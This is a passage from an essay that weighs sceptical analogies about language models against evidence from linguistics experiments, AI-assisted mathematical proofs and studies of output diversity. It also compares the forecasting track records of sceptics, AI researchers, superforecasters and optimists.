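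Bowers and Mitchell, who had run the experiment cited in the op-ed, were not persuaded. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), they argue that any learner would struggle with the shuffled languages, because a random shuffle has no word order to learn and a fixed shuffle requires a separate arbitrary order for every sentence length. They give more weight to the finding that GPT-2 learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that Kallini and colleagues had no principled way to rank one impossible language as more impossible than another.

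Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got results that favour Chomsky. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier for GPT-2 in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Local shuffling made eight of the nine languages harder, but in seven of them GPT-2 did as well or better when every sentence was reversed. The differences between real languages were also larger than those between a language and its altered versions. Their setup differed from the earlier one in how it split text into tokens and in some training settings, and they concede that these choices could have affected the results.

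Both experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on the matching version of English.

| Rule | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 17% |
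| Even positions first | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Partial reversal | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Marker four words later | 33% | 13% | 1% |

Within each family of newer models, the gap was smaller in larger models for nearly every rule except the random shuffle. This is close to what Chomsky predicted in his email. But the larger models had already learned English before Jia and colleagues trained them further on the altered text, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily a model would learn the altered text from scratch.

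People may not pass the test either. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply that shares authors with the 2024 study, cites a 2003 experiment in which adults learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Chomsky's side can answer that the adults treated it as a puzzle, and that brain scans suggested they were not using their usual language areas. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) suggests dropping the yes-or-no question and using models to find out which preferences make a language easy to learn.

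Chomsky's prediction failed as worded, because some impossible languages are much harder for models to learn than English. But most of those languages have badly scrambled word order, and he was largely right about reversed sentences. That is a real problem for using a language model as a theory of how children learn. It is a poor reason to expect models to be unoriginal, though, since a system that can learn languages no child could learn is less limited than a child in that respect.

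### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

The op-ed's other linguistic example is about interpretation. "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that nobody can reason with John. But because "John ate" means that John ate something, a program that reasons by analogy might take the first sentence to mean that John won't talk to anyone. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that programs like ChatGPT "may well" make this mistake because they cannot explain the rules of English syntax, but they didn't report trying it.

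Other people tried the op-ed's example sentence on ChatGPT within days. Aaronson found that ChatGPT seemed to interpret the words correctly according to context. A user of the forum MetaFilter, in the thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), got the answer that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions. These trials were casual, and Chomsky had been discussing the sentence in print since the 1980s, so the explanation might have been in ChatGPT's training data. Still, the results suggest that the sentence was a bad example.

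The claim about explaining syntax has had better tests. OpenAI released GPT-4 six days after the op-ed, and Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large Linguistic Models*, asked it to draw the tree diagrams linguists use to show how words group into phrases. It drew two trees for "I saw an elephant with binoculars", one for each meaning. Since that sentence is common in textbooks, they also tried "I fed my baby turtles", adapted from a joke in a webcomic. GPT-4 explained that either the baby ate turtles or the turtles were babies, and its trees mostly grouped the words correctly, though it got some details wrong. GPT-3.5, the ChatGPT model used for the op-ed, did much worse at diagramming the elephant sentence. The op-ed's claim was therefore roughly right about GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 made it out of date.

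Pohl, writing for the University of California, reports that a later version of the study found chatbots could analyse sentences like a trained linguist. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues disagree in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, where they found that OpenAI's o3-mini failed to generalise basic rules about phrases. It also had trouble with sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine but makes no sense. Many people also accept such sentences at first, so this second failure is weaker evidence than the first.

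### The Erdős problems

Neither the op-ed nor the column states outright that a model will never discover anything, but a reader could reasonably infer it from a claim that the technology "cannot" bring real understanding, or that its method works against new ideas. Mathematics is a good field in which to test this, because experts can usually tell whether a result is correct and whether anyone had already published it.

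The first prominent claim of this kind came in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Bloom called Weil's claim a "dramatic misrepresentation". The website listed the problems as "open" only because Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved them. Weil deleted the post.

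The episode fitted the plagiarism analogy well, since the answers were already in the literature. However, GPT-5 had searched the literature and pointed to the papers, and people at OpenAI, not the model, presented the results as new.

In January 2026 two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing system called Aristotle to solve Erdős Problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that the AI had solved it more or less autonomously, and that nobody seemed to have published the result before, although similar results with similar proofs existed.

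### Infinite speed in a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. They relate the change in speed at each point to the pressure, the friction within the fluid, any outside force and the motion of the fluid itself. The last of these makes the equations difficult, because a swirl can stretch and squeeze itself into a smaller, faster one. Friction counteracts this, but for a long time nobody knew whether it always prevents a smooth flow from "blowing up", or reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Real water can't reach infinite speed, so a blow-up would mean that the equations no longer describe the fluid well.

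In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. Its rules allow an outside force to help cause the blow-up if the force is smooth. Without the smoothness requirement the problem would be trivial, because an infinitely strong push could produce infinite speed. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a blow-up can happen under a smooth force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, that is about a century of continuous work.

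The model supplied the mathematical reasoning, and running it as thousands of agents let OpenAI explore far more possibilities in four days than a single agent could. The proof checker contributed no ideas, but it confirmed that every step follows from earlier ones, so mathematicians don't have to trust the agents or OpenAI. People still have to confirm that the statement in code is the theorem they care about. People also posed the problem, decided what would count as an answer and built up the theory of such equations over two centuries.

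Whether people also contributed the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about unpublished work he was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science and KDnuggets's *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) report both accounts.

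The two accounts may be partly compatible, since someone can hear that an approach is promising without seeing any of the work. Such a tip is valuable because choosing the right approach can be the hardest part of a problem, and mathematicians normally give credit for it. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI borrowed in a way that would worry someone who accepts the plagiarism analogy, but the tip would have passed between people, and the agents would still have had to turn it into a proof.

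On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, which is closer to what most mathematicians had wanted to know. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Tao's post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) reports that both proofs have computer-checkable versions. These mathematicians relied heavily on AI, so the credit for these proofs belongs to both people and models.

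### Two more theorems

In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and the computer scientist Andris Ambainis had proposed more than a decade earlier. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about a large body of data that a computer must read piece by piece. It means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer them with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean certified it, and Aaronson's post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) says that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

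That last detail bears on the op-ed's argument that such programs can predict but not explain, and cannot say "what could and could not be the case". The theorem states what could not be the case, and its proof explains why in a form people can follow.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, came the same month. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a smooth estimate.

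The prediction that models would discover nothing has failed. The systems that made discoveries used far more training and computing than the ChatGPT of 2023, and some had proof checkers. But they were still built around models that write one token at a time, the feature the column blamed for the lack of new ideas.

### What counts as new

A defender of the analogy can say that these proofs also recombine known techniques. They probably do, but so do most proofs by people. The op-ed praises the human mind for making "infinite use of finite means", a phrase from the linguist Wilhelm von Humboldt that describes recombination. If recombination is defined this broadly, "it can only recombine" is true of models but no longer implies a limit on what they can do.

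The philosopher Margaret Boden drew a more useful distinction in *The Creative Mind* (1990), between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in history. A literature search can often settle whether an idea is new in history. The ten Erdős solutions of October 2025 were not, but the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was. Boden also separated ideas that explore an existing way of thinking from those that change it, as non-Euclidean geometry changed what mathematicians meant by space. A critic could still predict that models will never change a way of thinking. Proving an old conjecture doesn't refute that prediction, because people had already posed the question.

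### Sameness in prose

The analogy works better for ordinary writing, where models' tendency to repeat ideas is a bigger problem than their copying of sentences. *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy et al., 2021) compared GPT-2's output with its training text. GPT-2's pairings of related words were less novel than those in human writing, but its overall sentence structures were at least as novel, apart from some long copied passages.

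In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river or a weaver. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. When writers had access to five AI ideas, readers rated their stories about 8% more novel than stories written without AI help, but the AI-assisted stories were more similar to one another. A writer who gets an idea from a model may not know that many others are getting the same one.

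In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts who didn't know who had written each proposal judged a model's ideas more novel than those of human researchers. But only about 200 of the model's 4,000 initial ideas were not duplicates. When researchers carried out some of the proposals in a follow-up study, the model's ideas lost their advantage.

Next-token prediction is probably not the main reason for the sameness. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that training on human ratings substantially reduced the variety of a model's answers. Further training can also make the prose less generic. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared trained writers and chatbots imitating 50 award-winning authors.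 Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the chatbots worked only from instructions and examples, but they preferred ChatGPT's versions after it was trained on an author's complete works. Training a model on one novelist's books so that it can write like that novelist is much closer to what most people mean by plagiarism than having a chatbot summarise arguments about Mars.

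## The predictions compared, and how other forecasters did

The table lists the main predictions made with the six analogies, sorted by subject. The last column gives the time from each claim to the first sound counterexample.

| Subject | What models would not do | Author and year | Kind of system named | Verdict | Time until failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Complete "Three plus five equals" | Bender and Koller, 2020 | Trained only on text | Failed | 5 months after their test |
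| Task | Learn that an object moves with its table | LeCun, 2022 | Trained on text, of any size | Failed | About 1 year |
| Task | Solve the A::B puzzle | Taelin, 2024 | GPTs | Failed | 1 day |
| Task | Plan without outside help | Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024 | Autoregressive models | Failed | About 1 year |
| Task | Produce anything new | Inferred from Chomsky and colleagues, 2023 | Chatbots like ChatGPT | Failed | About 3 years |
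| Task | Fill a grid with crossing words | Krishnan, 2024 | Models that answer in one pass | Failed only for a different kind | 5 months |
| Task | Do well on ARC by getting bigger | Chollet, 2024 | Models that answer straight away | Failed only for a different kind | 6 months |
| Task | Learn to drive in 20 hours | LeCun, 2024 | Language models | Held | – |
| Task | Predict what a program prints | Bender and Koller, 2020 | Trained only on code | Open | – |
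| Reliability | Become trustworthy through more data | Marcus and Davis, 2020 | Systems like GPT-3 | Held | – |
| Reliability | Become factual | LeCun, 2023 | Autoregressive models | Held | – |
| Reliability | Stay correct over long answers | LeCun, 2023 | Autoregressive models | Failed | About 1 year |
| Memorisation | Reproduce text from the web exactly | Chiang, 2023 | ChatGPT and similar models | Failed for some famous books | About 2 years |
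| Cost | Replace a good conventional algorithm | Marcus, 2025 | Language models | Held | – |
| Inner workings | Contain any model of the world | Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Trained only on text | Failed, in a toy world | Under 2 years |
| Inner workings | Find impossible languages harder than real ones | Chomsky and colleagues, 2023 | Language models | Failed as worded | About 1 year |
| Inner workings | Grasp meaning | Bender and Koller, 2020 | Trained only on text | Untestable | – |

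Eight of the nine claims about tasks have had a proper test, and seven of those failed, though two failed only for a different kind of system than the author had in mind. Of the five claims about reliability, memorisation and cost, two failed. Claims that a model would never do some task therefore failed more often. But the numbers are small, and someone else might have picked different claims. If both sorts of claim were equally likely to fail, a gap this wide would turn up by chance about one time in eight.

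The wording of the claims also explains some of the gap. A single success refutes the claim that models will never do a task, but the claim that they will still make things up stays true even if the error rate falls from one answer in five to one in five hundred. Predicting continued errors is therefore much safer than predicting that models will remain unable to do a task. It may also be more useful, since most users want to know whether they can trust a model's answer.

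Most of the failed claims about tasks concerned work that a program can check, such as sums, plans, ARC puzzles and formal proofs. Developers could and did reward models for getting these right. Four of the seven claims failed within six months. The claims that held are mostly about how reliably or efficiently a model does something.

Several verdicts depend on whether a reasoning model counts as a language model. In the table it does, unless the author limited the claim to models that answer straight away. A reader who always treats reasoning models as a separate kind would move the rows on planning, long answers and new results to "failed only for a different kind", leaving only three task claims that failed outright: the sum, the object on the table and the A::B puzzle.

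This is a poor record on tasks, but forecasting AI is hard, and the sceptics look bad only if other people did better.

### Gary Marcus's yearly predictions

Unlike most sceptics, Marcus publishes dated predictions every year and later grades them. *25 AI Predictions for 2025* sorts his forecasts by confidence, with 17 in the top group. He expected no artificial general intelligence (AGI) that year, little or no profit from AI models, more hallucinations and reasoning mistakes, and agents that were unreliable outside narrow uses. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 as correct.

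Most of these predictions look right. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor checked one of the more specific ones, that no single system would manage more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of the year, and agreed that it had come true.

However, nine of the 17 forecasts were that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits or limited regulation in the United States, and forecasts like that are usually right. A forecast repeated every year that AGI won't arrive that year, for example, will be wrong at most once. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its lower score may only mean that its forecasts were riskier. Both records are self-graded, and grading a forecast that uses a word like "unreliable" takes a lot of judgment.

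Some of Marcus's correct predictions were riskier. In December 2022 he predicted deaths associated with chatbots, and one was reported the next year. He was also right to disagree with Elon Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus also admits errors. He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, and when it got one that valued the company at more than $150 billion, he wrote that he was "flat out wrong about investors". He had also called 2024 the year of AI disillusionment, which he later said was overstated.

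His best-known forecast, from 2022, is harder to score. He said that pure scaling of language models would eventually run out, and by the end of 2025 he thought many people would agree that it had reached diminishing returns. If "pure scaling" means training larger base models on more text, he may well have been right, since much of the later progress came from reasoning training. But anyone who took him to mean that AI was about to slow down was badly misled, because the time horizons that METR measures have kept doubling every few months.

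The largest attempt to grade Marcus is *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026), by a programmer who goes by davegoldblatt. It used Claude and ChatGPT to score 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts against the evidence up to 2 March 2026. Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he did best when he pointed to a specific technical fault. No person verified the scores, so the exact proportions don't deserve much weight. But the result fits the table, where claims about existing faults lasted longer than claims about what models would never do.

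Marcus has also put money on his views. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on the ten tasks that Taylor later checked. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The tasks are:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging obituaries without inventing facts.
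4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description.
7. Write Pulitzer-quality books.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries.
10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI systems can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, so a win for Marcus would show only that Brundage was overconfident. The models that produced computer-checked proofs in 2026 have made the last task look much more achievable than it did in 2024. The books and screenplays are harder to predict, because a panel of judges has to decide what counts as Pulitzer quality.

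### Bryan Caplan's midterm

The economist Bryan Caplan, who is known for winning bets, gave ChatGPT the midterm exam from his labour economics course in late 2022, and it got a D. He wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that AI enthusiasm looked like "mass hysteria". He bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029.

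GPT-4 came out less than two months after the bet. Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, reports that GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. An A started at 60. He had expected a C that year, a B within three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029.

Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the exam had got into the training data, though friends who knew the field told him it hadn't. A new exam gave stronger evidence than their assurances. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that the model scored 74 out of 90 on his autumn 2023 midterm for a different course, where 50 was enough for an A.

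Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him, but he did not concede because he still saw a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck, so the bet is formally still open. Barnett was also cautious in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. He had graded GPT-4 himself, found that it narrowly got an A, and wasn't sure it could do so five times out of six.

Caplan's mistaken forecast didn't depend on any claim about how language models work. He treated AI as one more overhyped technology, which is a respectable way to forecast when one knows little about the details. But his base rate was for how often inventions live up to their promoters' promises, and a technology can fall short of those promises and still pass the six economics exams he bet on.

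Caplan's later bet fits the base rate better. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he bet against dramatic changes to the world economy by the end of 2044 because he expects AI, like electricity, to take decades to have its full effect.

Barnett lost a similar bet. He and Tamay Besiroglu, another AI researcher, offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur before 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists some of them, including a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded early and paid. Barnett was less sceptical than Caplan, but he too underestimated how fast models would improve.

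### An audit of Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron, who writes a popular newsletter, attacks the AI industry mainly on business grounds, though he has also said that the models can't get much better. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's predictions. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of them, without asking for good or bad ones, and then read the posts it linked to. He threw out any that ChatGPT had misread, that were unfalsifiable, or that were bound to come true.

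According to a Reddit user, one of the discarded predictions was Zitron saying that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. That would have counted against him, but Luu checked and found he had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised the money, so the prediction was correct but almost uninformative, because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other.

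Luu concludes that Zitron was "wrong on roughly everything" that could be scored. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% in both 2024 and 2025, and 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron also said that someone at Google should lose their job for forecasting that its Gemini chatbot would have 500 million users by the end of 2025. Gemini reached 750 million. In 2024 he argued that hallucinations would not become any rarer and that this limited what models could do.

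That last prediction is the closest to the deflationary analogies, and the reasoning behind it is common. People start from a real fault, assume that nobody can work around it, and infer a limit. Luu had pointed out in 2024 that you could already get fairly good code from a model by running it in a loop until the program compiled and passed its tests. The model still made mistakes, but the tests caught many of them.

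The audit has weaknesses. A chatbot chose the list of predictions, one person scored them, and Luu clearly has little patience with the subject. Luu expected the post to contain errors and has corrected at least one. Still, facts such as a company's revenue are the same whoever does the scoring. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* points out that Luu's examples of wrong predictions run up to November 2025, and that most of the later ones either can't be tested or haven't come due.

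Zitron and Marcus are both famous sceptics, but their scores are so far apart that it is not very useful to speak of a single track record for sceptics. Marcus mostly predicted that known problems would persist for another year, while Zitron predicted that growing companies would shrink.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. She got answers from 352 of them, about 21% of those she contacted. She repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 respondents, a 17% response rate.

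In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the two sets of answers with what had happened by 2023. The table shows a selection, with the result for theorems updated.

| Milestone | Median forecast, 2016 | Median forecast, 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
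| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 group seemed at first to have done well. Alexander counted six milestones that they had predicted too early and six too late. The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. They also predicted that some milestones, such as the one for poker, were years away when AI had already reached them.

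Respondents asked about something already achieved might have assumed that the question meant something harder. ChatGPT is a better test because it came out about three months after the survey. Alexander's judges thought it reached five more of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

The 2016 group may have been partly lucky. Alexander suggests that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the date. If a task feels medium-hard, they say six years, and in 2016 that happened to be about right. Between the surveys, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved six years if people had reasoned only in this way, and not at all if they had been forecasting a fixed date.

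The wording of the question also affected the answers. In 2016 the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the median was 2138. In her third survey, in 2023, 2,778 researchers answered, and the median for every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022. The median for every occupation was still much later, at 2116. The researchers' dates changed much more in the year after ChatGPT's release than in the previous six years.

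Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* notes that the 2016 group of researchers was too optimistic about robots and game-playing programs and too pessimistic about language and programming. Critics who compared language models to parrots or autocomplete made their claims in the area where the field as a whole was too pessimistic. Several of these critics said "never", whereas most researchers gave dates that were too late.

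### Forecasting contests

AI specialists may simply be bad at forecasting, so it helps to compare them with people who are good at it. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, held a contest for superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. They predicted the best AI scores by June 2022 on MMLU and on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions.

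| Test | Best score when they forecast | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |

The score on MATH rose about seven times as much as the superforecasters had expected, and they had considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected an even lower score than they did. He was also surprised by their forecast of 52% by 2025, but models reached roughly that score three years earlier.

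The timing makes this miss look a little worse than it was. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50%, one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%, so if Google had waited a week, the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. The forecasters had expected steady progress, but most of the gain came from one paper.

A year later Steinhardt did much better. The July 2023 scores fell near the middle of the range he forecast, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

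The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI and other risks. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Models reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Knowing the field seems to have helped, but the specialists still thought this result was unlikely. We can't learn much about calibration from one question, though, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen now and then.

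Prediction websites show a similar weakness. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts. The combined forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on the site's scoring scale across all questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI. Either AI is harder to predict, or Metaculus asks harder questions about it.

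Forecasters made smaller errors for 2025 than in 2021, but the larger errors were still underestimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The biggest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

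*I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could do 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time, which made the forecaster's prediction for the whole year look too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Taylor quotes its forecasts that AI's share of American electricity use will rise from 1% to 7% by 2030, and the share of working hours done with AI from 2% to 18%. The questions are good because they cover effects on the world and not just test scores, but nobody can grade the forecasts for several years.

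The sceptics look less unusual compared with these groups, because nearly everyone underestimated what language models would do in 2022 and 2023. But unlike someone who has said that a task is impossible in principle, the superforecasters and the researchers had given numbers, so they could see how far off they had been and adjust, as Steinhardt did.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Plenty of people have made the opposite mistake and expected too much of AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists.

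Hinton drew a conclusion about radiologists from just one of their tasks, reading scans. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses, so even a program that read every scan perfectly wouldn't have made his advice to medical schools correct.

Taylor's review grades 12 predictions about 2025. Marcus's prediction about the ten tasks was correct, another was partly correct, and ten were wrong. Nine of the wrong predictions overestimated AI, while the tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated reasoning models. The nine include Musk's prediction about AI smarter than any human and one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor judged Amodei's prediction false in any sense that matters, since counting lines of code is a poor measure.

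Victor Taelin, who lost $10,000 over the A::B puzzle, is also on the list. Later in 2024 he offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025, by which he meant a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. That prediction was also wrong. He seems to have been overconfident, rather than sceptical or optimistic.

Another of the nine was only somewhat early. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. A forecast can miss its date like this and still be a better guide to the future than a prediction that something will never happen.

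Ray Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on who grades his predictions. Luu's *Futurist predictions* traces the often-repeated claim that 86% of them came true to a count that treats 12 late ones as "essentially correct". Luu graded the same predictions and found that 7% were right.

### Predictions nobody recorded

The lack of a complete list of predictions weakens all of these comparisons. People remember striking predictions, such as claims that models would "never" do something they later did.

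Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose sceptics made 100 testable claims and 30 failed. If people remember 60% of the failures but only 10% of the claims that held, they will remember 18 failures and 7 successes. The sceptics will seem to have been wrong 72% of the time instead of 30%.

Even a careful observer can collect evidence selectively. In Vox's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong* (2024), a reporter who had covered AI for six years describes bookmarking confident claims that language models can't do some complex reasoning task, and often finding that GPT-4 already could. The reporter had also heard experts say that deep learning would never be any use for programming. These are real errors, but bookmarking only confident claims leaves out experts who made more moderate ones. The table at the start of this section has the same bias because it covers famous analogies,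 some of which became famous partly because their predictions failed.

Selection also affects the record of optimistic predictions. Taylor notes that people who make notable predictions about the next year or two tend to expect AI to be impressive, so a list of such predictions will mostly show people expecting too much. People who expect little change from one year to the next rarely announce it.

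Time also affects the two kinds of error differently. A "never" claim can go from held to failed but not back, so any fixed list of them will look worse as the years pass. A claim that AI will do something by 2025 is settled permanently in 2025, even if AI does it nine months later.

Luu was right to leave out Zitron's untestable statements, since they could not be scored, but this lets a commentator protect a record by becoming less specific. Zitron once wrote that he no longer found it very useful to attach dates to his predictions, and Luu wonders whether this was a reaction to having missed so many.

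A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by writing down probabilities in advance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names two tasks in each of five subjects, including video games and mathematics. It gives AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should do about five of the ten tasks. Nine would suggest that the probabilities were too low, and one that they were too high.

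## Why these analogies persuade

Many of the limits inferred from these analogies turned out to be wrong, but the analogies remain popular, even among people who know the technology well. One reason is that they get a lot right. A base model learns by predicting text, it stores some passages, and its training does not reward it for telling the truth. The analogies also explain mistakes that would be baffling in a person. In 2023, lawyers in the American case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. They would probably have looked the decisions up if they had thought of ChatGPT as autocomplete.

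The analogies also help counter a real bias. People readily see a mind behind fluent text, as their reactions to ELIZA showed in the 1960s. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that about two-thirds of the 300 Americans they surveyed thought ChatGPT might have at least some conscious experience, and that those who used it more often were more inclined to think so. It is reasonable to tell them that fluency is weak evidence of a mind. But the analogies make it very easy to mistake a reason to doubt that a model has some ability for a reason to think it lacks that ability.

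### From a description to a limit

Millière and Buckner named this mistake the redescription fallacy. In their example, it is accurate to describe a piano as a collection of hammers striking strings, but that doesn't show that a piano can't produce harmony. Nor does describing a brain as a collection of firing neurons show that brains can't think. Such an argument works only with evidence that a system fitting the description could not have the ability in question.

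The way something works does sometimes limit what it can do. A pianist can't make a note grow louder after striking it, because the hammer has left the string and nothing adds energy to it. To establish a limit in the same way, the claim that a model "only predicts the next token" would need an explanation of why predicting tokens rules out, say, planning a rhyme.

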